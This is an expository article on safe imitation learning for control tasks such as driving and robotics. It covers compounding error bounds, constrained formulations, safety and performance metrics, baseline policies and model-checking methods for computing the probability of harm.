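# How safe imitation learning is tested on control tasks where violations are costly

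## Imitation learning and how it becomes unsafe

Imitation learning trains a controller from recordings of a task done well, without a written definition of good performance. The controller may steer a car, fly a drone or move a robot arm, and the recordings may come from a person or another controller. Safe imitation learning adds limits, such as staying on the track or keeping clear of other cars, because copying alone does not guarantee that the controller will meet them. Researchers therefore test safe methods and ordinary imitation on the same task and count the violations. Interpreting those counts requires knowing how the ordinary methods work and where they fail.

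Learning from examples is useful because many tasks are easier to show than to specify. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as their example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng both knew how to drive, but did not believe they could write down how much weight to give each factor.

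### The basic terms

A *state* describes the system at one moment. For a racing car, it might include position, heading and speed. An *action* is what the controller does at that moment, such as setting the steering angle and throttle. The *policy* is the rule that chooses an action from the state, and is often a neural network. The *dynamics* determine the next state, sometimes partly at random. An *episode* is one run of the task from a starting state to its end, and its length in steps is the *horizon*, written T below. A *demonstration* is a recorded episode in which an expert chooses the actions.

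These pieces and a *reward*, a number for how well each step serves the task, together form a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of sequential choice. In imitation learning, the learner has demonstrations instead of a reward.

### How the ordinary methods copy

Behavior cloning, the simplest method, uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. It needs no simulator and no further help from the expert.

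*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which keeps consulting the expert during training. In the original version, a first policy learns from the expert's own runs. That policy then acts, the expert supplies the right action for every state it reaches, and the next policy trains on the old and new data together. The cycle repeats, and DAgger returns the policy that does best in validation. In early rounds the expert may also control the system part of the time, because a poor first policy reaches states that a better one will never reach.

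Apprenticeship learning tries to recover a reward first. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) might record the current lane and whether the car has just hit another. The weights w are unknown. For any policy π one can estimate its expected features,

μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ],

where γ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less. Since the reward is linear, the policy's expected total reward is w·μ(π). It follows that a policy whose expected features lie within ε of the expert's also earns within ε of the expert's total, for every weight vector of size at most 1, so nobody has to know the true weights. The algorithm looks for weights under which the expert beats all policies found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and stops once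 the margin falls to ε.

Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, does not need the hand-picked list of features. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) trained a classifier to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the policy's, and rewarded the policy for pairs that the classifier could not tell from the expert's. When the classifier can no longer separate them, the policy visits the same states and takes the same actions about as often as the expert. But the policy must act in the environment repeatedly during training, which usually means training in a simulator.

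### Small errors that grow

Behavior cloning fits the policy only on states along the expert's path. One slightly wrong action puts the system in a state a little off that path, where the policy has had less training and errs more readily, and the next state may lie further off still. The usual name for this is compounding error. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting guarantee worsens with the square of the horizon. In the notation of Ross and Bagnell's later paper with Gordon, it reads

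J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Here π* is the expert, J is the expected total cost of an episode when each step costs between 0 and 1, and ε is the policy's rate of wrong actions in states the expert visits. The bound holds for any cost in that range, so it also holds when unsafe steps cost 1 and all others cost 0. J is then the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode.

The probability of making a mistake within T steps is at most Tε. After the first mistake, nothing limits where the system goes, so in the worst case it incurs the full cost of 1 on every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying Tε by T gives the bound of T²ε.

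Suppose the expert is never unsafe and the clone errs once in a thousand steps, so ε = 0.001. The bound then allows 10 unsafe steps in a 100-step episode, 90 in a 300-step episode, and 1,000 in a 1,000-step episode, which is every step. If each mistake caused only one unsafe step and didn't affect later steps, the figures would be 0.1, 0.3 and 1. For the bound to guarantee an average of at most 0.01 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, the error rate would have to be one in a hundred million.

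The same argument gives a smaller bound on the chance that an episode contains any unsafe step. If the expert is safe, an unsafe step requires at least one mistake by the learner, so this chance is at most Tε, or 10% for the 100-step episode. The quadratic bound is larger because it also counts the unsafe steps that can follow the first mistake. The linear bound matters more when a crash ends the episode.

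Some problems do reach the quadratic bound. Ross and colleagues showed the mechanism in a small experiment with a kart-racing game, where the track floats in space and the kart can fall off at any point. Adding more laps of human steering did not make the cloned policy fall less often, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover from the edge. With DAgger, which added one lap of new data per round, the policy never fell after 15 rounds.

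DAgger's guarantee replaces T²ε with uTε, apart from a constant, and ε is now the error rate on states that the learner's own policies reach. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the episode if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. With u = 5, the bound in the 1,000-step example drops from 1,000 unsafe steps to 5. In tasks with costly violations, a wrong action often does damage that even the expert cannot undo. In that case, u can grow as large as T and the advantage disappears.

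Researchers dispute how well the quadratic bound describes practice. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that cloning with the logarithmic loss, a standard training objective, needs demonstrations only in proportion to episode length if the expert is deterministic, the same policy is used at every time step, and the policy class can represent the expert. An episode ten times as long then requires ten times as many demonstrations, rather than the hundred times as many required by the older analysis. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap in total reward between the cloned policy and the expert, measured on a common scale, did not grow as episodes became longer.

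Some theory of imitation learning counts any action that differs from the expert's as an error. With continuous actions, this makes the error rate close to 1 however good the copy, because a steering angle of 0.201 counts as wrong where the expert chose 0.200. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) measured the size of the deviation instead. They constructed systems in which disturbances die out quickly by themselves and the expert is smooth and deterministic. They proved that when any smooth, deterministic copy is run on these systems, its error exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. In the proof, the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which of two systems it is controlling, and imitating the expert well enough makes one of the two unstable. In their simulation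 of such a system, applying no control at all ended with smaller errors than the learned policies.

The result is weaker when the policy commits to a short sequence of actions at a time, which roboticists call action chunking, or when the expert's data cover a wider range of states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) starts from this lower bound and studies both remedies. Simchowitz and colleagues built their system to be hard. The walking robot of Foster and colleagues also has continuous actions but showed no such growth. The effect of episode length therefore seems to depend on the task, and a low violation count over 100 steps is weak evidence about the count over 1,000.

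### Three faults that closer copying leaves in place

The demonstrations may contain no failures, since experts seldom crash a vehicle on purpose to show what to avoid. Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that this lack of negative examples biases what the learner infers. If no recorded run crosses a certain patch of ground, the patch may be dangerous or just off the route, and the learner can't tell which from the recordings. A policy can match the expert perfectly in every recorded state and still drive across that patch.

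The expert may be unsafe, and a learner that copies it successfully can then be unsafe too. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on deliberately bad driving, in which one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes and hit as many other cars as possible. The method succeeded in copying this behavior. The expected value of the collision feature was 0.1167 in the demonstration and 0.1332 under the learned policy. The inferred weight on collisions was positive, so the recovered reward increased with collisions.

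Experts that are meant to respect limits can also violate them. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) used an optimizing controller as the expert on a simulated race track, and it broke the limits in 31 of 120 episodes. Policies that cloned it on data gathered through DAgger broke them in 55 of 360. The researchers then gave the expert a safety filter, which replaces a proposed action with a nearby one judged safe. The filtered expert had no violations, but its clones still had them in 24 of 360 episodes. Correcting the expert therefore removed more than half of the clones' violations, and the rest came from errors in copying.

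Finally, the inferred reward may capture the goal but miss the hazard. Zhou and Li describe a grid world where the demonstrations never entered the unsafe cells but the learned policy was likely to. Ho and Ermon explain that methods of this family are vulnerable because the learner has to express the expert's behavior as a reward from a restricted class. If no reward in that class explains the behavior, the resulting policy need not resemble the expert's. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee has the same limit. When the features cannot express part of the true reward, the policy may fall short by an amount proportional to the largest value of that part, and the worst case is a severe penalty for a hazard that has no feature of its own.

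### Reward within a budget

Because a single reward can hide a hazard in this way, much of the safety literature keeps two accounts. A constrained Markov decision process has a reward r for the task and a separate cost c for unsafe steps. Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard form, in which one looks for the policy π that solves

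maximize E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d₀.

The budget d₀ is the largest expected cost the policy may incur, even if exceeding it would earn more reward.

The budget limits only the average cost, so a policy can meet it and still have rare episodes with very high costs. Without discounting, a policy with a cost of 10 in every episode meets a budget of 10, and so does a policy with no cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 1,000 in the hundredth. Measures of the worst episodes, such as CVaR, exist for this reason. *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), describes three levels of safety. The weakest includes limits on expected cost, the second requires constraints to hold with at least a stated probability, and the strongest requires them to hold at every step.

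In imitation learning the reward r is unknown, so Shao and colleagues replace the upper line of the problem with GAIL's aim of matching the expert's states and actions. They set the budget at the expert's own expected cost, estimated from the demonstrations. This is convenient when nobody has stated a limit, but the budget will be high if the expert was careless.

### What a safe method receives

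Brunke and colleagues divide a control problem into dynamics, safety constraints and task objective, each of which may be known, partly known or unknown. Safe imitation methods differ widely in how much they assume is known about each, and these differences often matter more than the algorithms.

Some methods use a written safety rule. Zhou and Li state the rule in a formal logic, for instance that the probability of reaching an unsafe cell within 64 steps must stay below a chosen bound. A program called a model checker computes this probability for each candidate policy. If a policy breaks the rule, the program returns paths that lead to unsafe states, which substitute for the failures that the expert never demonstrated. The method requires a finite model that specifies every transition probability and marks every unsafe state.

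A cost signal is less demanding because the learner needs no model as long as it can practice. The designer supplies a sensor reading or a formula that assigns a cost to unsafe steps. Papers differ in what they assume is known. Shao and colleagues assume a known cost and an unknown limit. They contrast this with work by Cheng and colleagues, in which both are known, and with work by Malik and colleagues, in which the task reward is known and the learner must infer the constraint.

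Other methods use known dynamics. Cao and Borrelli know how their simulated car moves, so their filter can predict whether the car will stay on the track after a proposed action followed by an emergency maneuver. Training then moves the policy's actions toward those the filter would allow.

A fourth group uses only safe demonstrations. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, train policies to comply with constraints that the expert's runs exhibit. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, infer an unknown constraint from runs that never violate it. They assume that the task reward is known and that the expert does about as well as the constraint permits. They learn an approximate model of the dynamics near the demonstrations and use it to generate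 paths that would have earned more reward than the expert's. The method treats these paths as probable violations because the expert did not take them, and none has to be run on a real system. If the expert missed a better path through inattention, the method would mistake it for a probable violation.

The last group of methods learns from both safe and unsafe behavior, with the unsafe runs either labeled as behavior to avoid or mixed in with the safe ones. ICSDICE, by Quan and colleagues, learns from a fixed set of expert runs and a second set from policies that may have broken the constraint, without interacting with the environment. Zhang and colleagues use it as their main point of comparison. However, collecting the second set on a real machine may itself be dangerous.

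These differences limit what a comparison can show. If a method with a cost signal violates constraints less often than plain GAIL, which has none, the result shows that the signal and the algorithm help in combination. Separating their effects requires giving the baseline the same signal. Knowledge of the dynamics can distort a comparison even more, because the exponential lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics, so a method that knows them avoids the hardest version of the problem. Cao and Borrelli address this by giving their penalty-based baseline the same expert and filter as their own method and, in one variant, the same number of filter calls.

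Unequal information biases a comparison less when the better-performing method had less of it. If Zhang and colleagues' method recovers a constraint more accurately than ICSDICE without any unsafe runs, the missing data cannot explain its advantage. The two methods still have unequal information about the reward, because Zhang and colleagues' method receives the complete task reward function, while ICSDICE has only the rewards recorded in its data.

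An evaluation of a method's safety should include its practice and the expert help it receives. A method that practices may break the limits many times before it produces a safe policy, and counting only the finished policy's violations leaves these out. They are harmless in a simulator, but on a real vehicle they could do more harm than the finished policy prevents.

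## Measures of safety and task performance, and the policies compared

Researchers can measure safety by counting the episodes or steps with violations, or by adding up the total cost. They can do this during training or afterwards, and can score task performance separately or combine it with safety in one number. Adding a third policy to the earlier pair with a mean cost of 10 shows how much these choices matter.

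Suppose three policies each run for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, and each unsafe step adds 1 to the episode's cost. Policy A has no cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 1,000 in the other, where every step is unsafe. Policy B has 10 unsafe steps in every episode. Both reach the goal every time and earn a *return*, or total task reward, of 20 per episode. Policy C stands still and has zero cost and zero return. The budget is a mean cost of 25 per episode, the limit used in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), which introduced a set of simulated robot tasks called Safety Gym.

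| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| Unsafe steps, as a share of all steps | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Mean episodic cost | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Mean cost divided by the budget | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 20% of episodes | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 1% of episodes | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |

All three policies meet the budget. A and B have the same mean cost, but A has violations in a far smaller share of episodes, while B has a lower CVaR. A is much better if a single unsafe step can kill someone, but B is better if the harm comes from staying too long in a bad state, as when a motor overheats.

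### Measures of safety

The most direct measure is the probability that an episode ever reaches an unsafe state:

P(π) = Pr( sₜ ∈ U for some t ≤ T ),

where U is the set of unsafe states and the policy π chooses the actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) calls a policy feasible only if this probability is zero. Zhou and Li's model checker calculates it. The measure treats one unsafe step and a thousand alike, and it depends on the horizon. With a constant risk of 0.1% per step, the probability is 6% over 64 steps and 63% over 1,000, so figures for different horizons are not comparable.

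Without a complete model, researchers run the policy and estimate this probability by the violation rate, the share of N test episodes with at least one violation:

V = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[Cᵢ > 0].

Here Cᵢ is the total cost of episode i, and the bracket equals 1 if that cost is positive and 0 otherwise. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) use the term this way in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. But *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) uses nearly the same name for the fraction of all steps that have a violation. By that definition A and B both have a rate of 1%, although B violates the limit in every episode. A rate of zero is also only an estimate, with a confidence interval that depends on the number of episodes.

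Mean episodic cost, (1/N) Σᵢ Cᵢ, reflects how long violations last and, if the cost function grades severity, how severe they are. Safety Gym's benchmark tasks do not grade severity. A step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe, whether it enters a marked hazard area or touches a moving obstacle. The mean also does not distinguish A from B.

Dividing the mean cost by the budget makes tasks with different budgets comparable. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute

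normalized cost = (C + ε) / (κ + ε),

where C is the policy's mean cost, κ is the budget and ε is a small number that keeps the ratio finite when the budget is zero. A value below 1 counts as safe. Their benchmark, DSRL, consists of recorded runs from 38 simulated tasks, and they report the ratio for several learning methods.

An average of this ratio can hide violations, because a task well under budget can offset one that is over. Behavior cloning on safe runs alone averages 0.60 over 15 Safety Gymnasium tasks but exceeds the budget on two of them, with ratios of 1.10 and 1.07. A few very high ratios can also inflate the average. Cloning all runs, safe and unsafe, averages 2.30, but three tasks with a speed limit account for 63% of the sum of the ratios, and the other twelve average 1.06.

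Steps below the cost limit can also offset violations within an episode. If the limit is 1 per step, a step with cost 0 and a step with cost 2 give a net excess of zero. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* prevents this by summing only the positive part of each step's excess, max(0, c − limit), where c is the step's cost.

CVaR measures the bad end of the distribution. To calculate it, one sorts the episodes from most to least costly and averages the worst fraction α:

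CVaR_α = (1/αN) × (sum of the αN largest episode costs).

For A, the worst 20 episodes contain one cost of 1,000 and nineteen of zero, so their average cost is 50. At α = 5% the average is 200, and at 1% it is 1,000. The result depends heavily on α, and a small α leaves few episodes to average. Some papers report the confidence level, 1 − α, instead, so CVaR at a confidence level of 80% covers the worst 20% of episodes.

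*RAIL* (2017) showed that GAIL's policies had a much higher CVaR than the experts on most of the control tasks tested, meaning that very costly episodes were more frequent or more extreme. Costs came from the expert's own cost function for the task, so a high value means a very bad episode but not necessarily a broken safety limit. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) uses the mean cost plus λ times CVaR as its training objective. With CVaR taken over the worst 20%, this sum is higher for A (10 + 50λ) than for B (10 + 10λ) whenever λ is positive.

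For violations during training, which *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) treats as a separate concern from those of the final policy, Ray and colleagues use a cost rate:

ρ = total cost during training / total steps during training.

With a budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a training run meets the budget on average if ρ is at most 0.025. The simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, so even a run exactly at this limit would include 250,000 unsafe steps.

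Ray and colleagues chose a rate over a total because it allows comparison between runs of different lengths. They acknowledge two drawbacks: a much longer run can average away a dangerous beginning, and a run whose cost swings widely can have the same rate as a steady one. The documentation of OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, addresses the swings with two further figures, the largest violation during training and how often the cost stays below the limit. (Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to earn reward.)

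A final group of measures counts interventions. For a safety filter, the intervention rate is

I = steps at which the filter changed the action / all steps.

When a human supervises, researchers can count either the takeovers or the steps under the supervisor's control. One takeover of 50 steps and 50 takeovers of one step each give the same step count but different takeover counts. Neither count measures the size of the corrections, which requires the average distance between the proposed and executed actions.

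The intervention rate measures how often the filter changes the policy's actions, whether or not those actions would have caused a violation. A low rate may mean that the policy rarely proposes dangerous actions or that the filter misses them, while a high rate may come from an unsafe policy or from a filter that changes harmless actions. The violation rate with the filter running helps to tell these cases apart, and running the policy in simulation without the filter shows what it would have done alone.

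### Measures of the task

Imitation learning has two possible yardsticks for the task: how closely the policy resembles the expert, and how well it does the job. The distance between expected features belongs to the first kind. In the notation of Abbeel and Ng, it is

‖μ(π) − μ(π*)‖,

where μ(π) contains the policy's discounted average features and μ(π*) the expert's. Besides missing any hazard that has no feature, this distance penalizes a policy for being safer than its expert. If the expert's collision feature is 0.02, a policy at 0 and a policy at 0.04 are equally far away.

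Action error is the average difference between the policy's action and the expert's in recorded states, often the squared difference:

E = (1/n) Σⱼ ‖π(sⱼ) − aⱼ‖²,

summed over n recorded steps. It is cheap and safe to measure because nobody has to run the policy. For the same reason, it leaves out the states that the policy's own mistakes would lead to, where errors compound.

A dangerous action can also have a low error. Suppose the expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time, with a steering action of −1, and on the right the other half, with +1. A policy that always steers right has a squared error of 0 in half the cases and 4 in the rest, an average of 2. A policy that steers straight at the obstacle, with action 0, has an average error of only 1, so it scores better even though it crashes.

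Return is the total task reward, and researchers usually report its mean over episodes. They can use it even when the learner never saw the reward. Return may rise with unsafe behavior, and many benchmarks are deliberately designed this way. Liu, Luo and colleagues limited where simulated robots may go and made the forbidden direction easier or more rewarding, so a learner unaware of the limit tends to break it. A high return in such a task may indicate violations. If the reward already includes a penalty for unsafe steps, reporting return and cost side by side counts the same violations twice.

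Time to finish is a suitable performance measure for races and deliveries, but an average over only the finished runs leaves out the failures. A policy that finishes 10 of 100 laps in 20 seconds each and crashes in the rest looks faster than one that finishes all 100 in 25 seconds each. Researchers therefore need to report the completion rate with the average time, or count each unfinished run as taking the full time limit.

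Success rate is the share of episodes in which the policy completes the task. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't distinguish a smooth run from a near miss, or a minor failure from a severe one. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that the severity of a failure has no effect on the success rate in a driving benchmark.

### Joining the two kinds of measure

Comparing several methods usually requires a rule for choosing between a safer policy and a more capable one. Ray and colleagues rank any policy that fails the constraint below every policy that meets it. Among policies that meet it and have trained for equally long, one ranks above another if it is better on return or training cost rate and no worse on the other. Liu, Guo and colleagues also put safety first, and rank the safe method with the highest reward as the best.

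This rule reflects the idea that high return cannot make up for exceeding a safety limit, but it also fails a policy that is only slightly over budget. With a budget of 25, A and B both rank above C on return. With a budget of 9, A and B both fail, and C, which does not move, ranks first. If the rule uses only mean cost and return, it cannot separate A from B under either budget.

Ray and colleagues compared two constrained learners on 18 Safety Gym tasks, scaling return and excess cost so that PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that ignores costs, scores 1 on each. PPO-Lagrangian, which raises its penalty on cost while the policy is over the cost limit and lowers it afterwards, scored 0.24 on return and 0.026 on excess cost. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which recalculates its penalty at each update, scored 0.784 on return and 0.593 on excess cost. If 0.026 counts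 as close enough to zero to meet the limit, PPO-Lagrangian ranks above CPO with less than a third of its return.

A penalty-weighted sum avoids the cliff:

score = return − λ × cost.

A and B both score 20 − 10λ and C scores 0, so C wins only if λ exceeds 2. Ray and colleagues object that no formula gives the right λ for a desired level of safety before training. If λ is too small, the learner behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the learner may learn nothing. The objection is strongest when λ is used in training, but an arbitrary choice of λ also decides which policy wins when λ is used only in the final score.

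Driving researchers often combine task performance and safety into one score by multiplying them. In CARLA, a driving simulator, the driving score is the percentage of the route completed times a penalty factor that starts at 1. According to *TransFuser* (2022), which presents a driving policy trained by imitation, each collision with a pedestrian multiplies the factor by 0.50, each collision with a vehicle by 0.60, each collision with a fixed object by 0.65, and each red-light violation by 0.70.

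Under this rule, driving farther can lower the score. A car that completes the route but hits four vehicles scores 100 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 13. If it stops halfway, after two collisions, it scores 50 × 0.6² = 18. *PlanT 2.0* describes this effect, which is strongest on long routes, and reports a normalized score on those routes to avoid it. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that policies on version 2.0 of the CARLA leaderboard never scored above 6.8 out of 100 and could raise their scores by stopping early. It adds that version 2.1 changed the penalty to reward finishing the route.

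*Safety2Drive* (2025) uses a penalty that adds up infractions before dividing:

P = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ cⱼnⱼ),

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is their weight, for instance 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.70 for hitting a vehicle. Four vehicle collisions on the full route now give 100 / 3.8 = 26, and two on half the route give 50 / 2.4 = 21. At a constant infraction rate, this score always rises with distance, so stopping no longer pays. Both formulas still exchange harm for progress. A car that hits one pedestrian and finishes the route scores 50 under either of them, the same as a car that drives half the route without touching anyone.

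A trade-off curve lets researchers compare methods without first choosing an exchange rate between return and cost. They train each method at several budgets or penalty weights and plot return against cost. A method whose curve is higher at every cost is better whatever the budget, but if the curves cross, the better method depends on the budget. Plotting the curves requires many more training runs. The curves also have the weaknesses of the measures on their axes, so A and B occupy the same point if the horizontal axis shows mean cost.

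Averaging over the curve or reducing it to a ratio loses much of this information. Liu, Guo and colleagues train at three budgets and average the results. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) divides the percentage of cost removed by the percentage of return lost, so a policy with no cost and no return always scores 1.

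Another joint measure counts an episode as a success only if the policy reaches the goal without any violation. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* uses this definition. Under this measure, A scores 99%, and B and C both score 0%. The measure suits tasks in which any violation ruins the result, but it gives the same score to a policy that always reaches the goal but commits a brief violation each time and to one that never moves. Reporting violations and missed goals separately distinguishes these two policies.

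Many papers also rescale their results against a reference, and a score of 1 means different things in different papers. Ray and colleagues divide return by that of unconstrained PPO. Liu, Guo and colleagues use the lowest and highest returns observed for the task:

normalized return = (R − r_min) / (r_max − r_min).

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) rescales returns so that 1 is the return of a constrained learner that knows the true costs. A safe policy can exceed 1 on this scale if the constrained learner is weak. If 1 is instead the return of an unconstrained learner, a safe policy may be unable to reach it, because the unconstrained learner collects reward in places a safe policy must avoid. Readers therefore need the reference learner's raw results to interpret rescaled returns.

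### When scoring stops at the first violation

Some researchers withhold credit for anything a policy achieves after breaking a limit. Liu, Luo and colleagues report feasible reward, which they define as the reward collected before the first violation:

F = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ), summed over the steps before the first violation.

If reward arrives evenly, B's score depends on when the first of its ten unsafe steps occurs. B scores 18 of 20 points if that step comes after 900 steps but only 2 if it comes after 100, although the number of violations and the cost are the same. A scores nothing in its one bad episode, which is unsafe from the first step, and averages 19.8. A stricter version counts reward only from episodes without any violation, so B scores zero. Liu, Luo and colleagues describe their measure in both ways, so the definition matters when comparing their figures with others.

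Ending the episode at the first violation changes the cost as well as the return. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) uses this rule in training and argues that a policy need not learn how to continue after a violation, because an ideal policy never commits one. If a test uses the same rule, no episode of A or B can cost more than 1. A's mean cost falls from 10 to 0.01 and B's from 10 to 1, so the two now differ by a factor of 100 even though neither policy's behavior has changed.

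The rule is reasonable when the first violation is a crash that would end the run anyway. When the system could continue, the rule hides whether the policy would recover from a small violation or make it worse, which is how B differs from A's bad episode.

Ending an episode when a violation occurs can even reward the violation. Suppose a policy loses one point of reward per step, to encourage speed. A policy that finishes safely in 100 steps has a return of −100, and one that crashes at step 10 has a return of −10. The policy that crashes gets the better task score unless the designer adds a large penalty for crashing or counts the missing steps in the return.

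### The policies worth comparing

A cost of 10 or a return of 20 means little until the reader knows what other policies achieve on the same task. The first comparison is with plain imitation, which shows how much harm comes from copying alone. The plain imitation policy should use the same demonstrations and type of network as the safe method, so that the safety mechanism is the main difference. This comparison also shows whether the task is hard enough to test safety. In the DSRL results, cloning all runs without regard to safety kept the average cost within budget on six of the 15 Safety Gymnasium tasks, so meeting the budget on those six is very little evidence that a safe method works.

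Imitation of filtered demonstrations means cloning only the recorded runs that stayed within the limit. It requires knowing which runs those were, but no new algorithm. A more elaborate method improves on data selection only if it outperforms this baseline. On the 15 tasks, filtering reduced the average cost from 2.30 to 0.60 times the budget, but also reduced the normalized return from 0.34 to 0.27.

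However, cloning only safe runs doesn't guarantee a safe policy. On one DSRL driving task, with sparse traffic on a hard road, it raised the cost from 1.80 to 3.25 times the budget. Filtering leaves fewer runs to learn from, and the policy can still drift into states that none of them cover.

When a safe method uses a filter at run time, the plain imitation policy should also be tested with that filter. Otherwise, safety that comes from the filter is attributed to the training method. If the plain policy with the filter is as safe and finishes the task as well, the special training had no benefit. If it is as safe but slower, or needs many more filter interventions, the special training helped the policy work within the limits. Testing both policies without the filter then shows how safely each has learned to act on its own.

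A penalty method, the simplest alternative to constrained training, lowers the reward when a policy behaves unsafely. Its results can be very uneven. Liu, Luo and colleagues tested one that infers unsafe actions from demonstrations and penalizes them. On a highway task with a speed limit, it had the lowest violation rate of the four methods, 14%, but a feasible reward of −19.3. Their own method violated the limit in 24% of runs and had a feasible reward of −0.9. On a simulated pendulum task, the penalty method violated its constraint in every run.

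*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* explains that penalties for failures early in training can make a learner so cautious that it avoids the hazard and never completes the task. A fair comparison therefore tests several penalty weights and reports the results for all of them, because a badly chosen weight makes the penalty method easy to beat.

Comparing a method with a constrained learner given the true cost shows how much the method loses by having to infer what is unsafe. If both do equally well, more information about the cost might not help much. If both fail, the task or the training algorithm is probably the obstacle. The constrained learner is not an upper limit, because Liu, Luo and colleagues found that methods which had to infer the constraint could outperform it on some of the easier tasks. It may also be unsafe. The Constrained Decision Transformer, which Burnwal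 and colleagues use as their reference, had an average cost of 1.01 times the budget on the 15 Safety Gymnasium tasks in DSRL.

The expert's own results show whether the demonstrations are safe and what level of performance is possible. They can also show that safety need not reduce return. In a task where a simulated car pushes a box to a goal, Papadopoulos and Vouros report that the human demonstrator achieved a return of 7.46 at zero cost, while a reinforcement learner that ignored safety achieved 1.50 at a cost of 245. Expressing other policies' returns as a share of 1.50 would set too low a standard, because the demonstrator achieved about five times that return without any violations.

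A policy that does nothing is the easiest comparison to run and the most often instructive, because some learned policies barely improve on it. Such policies can still look successful in a table that lists only costs. On the tasks with Safety Gym's four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian nearly met the cost budget with a normalized return of 0.0. In DSRL, a method called CPQ had a normalized return and a cost of 0.0 on a task where a simulated ant should run in a circle.

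A policy that does nothing also has to be tested, because it isn't always safe. A stationary robot may be in the path of a moving obstacle, a car that stops on a highway endangers the traffic behind it, and a drone that turns off its motors in flight falls. In such tasks, researchers can add a simple emergency maneuver, such as pulling over or landing, as a second minimal policy.

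## Probabilities of harm computed on small models

When a task has few states and researchers know the probability of every transition, they can calculate how likely a policy is to cause harm instead of estimating it from test runs. The calculation has no sampling error, so researchers can use it to distinguish a risk of 0.04% from zero, which would take thousands of runs in simulation. Zhou and Li built an imitation method around this calculation and compared it with plain apprenticeship learning. Later researchers applied similar calculations to cloned neural networks and teams of drones.

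### How a model checker computes the probability

Once a policy fixes the action in every state, a Markov decision process becomes a *Markov chain*, which consists of the states and the probabilities of moving between them. Zhou and Li write the safety rule for this chain in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for the probabilities of events over time. Their rule for a grid world is

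P≤p* [ true U≤64 unsafe ].

U means "until", and the brackets describe paths on which "true" holds until an unsafe state occurs within 64 steps. "True" always holds, so it places no condition on the earlier states. The rule therefore requires the probability of entering an unsafe state within 64 steps to be at most p*.

The probability follows from a simple recursion. Let xₙ(s) be the probability of entering an unsafe state within n steps from state s. It is always 1 if s itself is unsafe. For every other state, x₀(s) = 0 and

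xₙ₊₁(s) = Σ T(s, s′) xₙ(s′), summed over the next states s′,

where T(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy. Suppose a cell has a 10% chance per step of a slip into an unsafe cell and a 90% chance of staying put. Then x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. After 64 rounds, the value for the starting state is the probability in the rule. Zhou and Li used the model checker PRISM for this step.

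### Learning from counterexamples

If the probability exceeds p*, a program called COMICS generates a counterexample. Because the rule allows some unsafe paths, the counterexample is a set of paths into unsafe states, rather than a single path, whose probabilities add up to more than p*. The method uses as few paths as possible. For example, if p* is 20% and the unsafe paths have probabilities of 9%, 7%, 5% and 2%, the three most likely paths are enough, since they add up to 21%.

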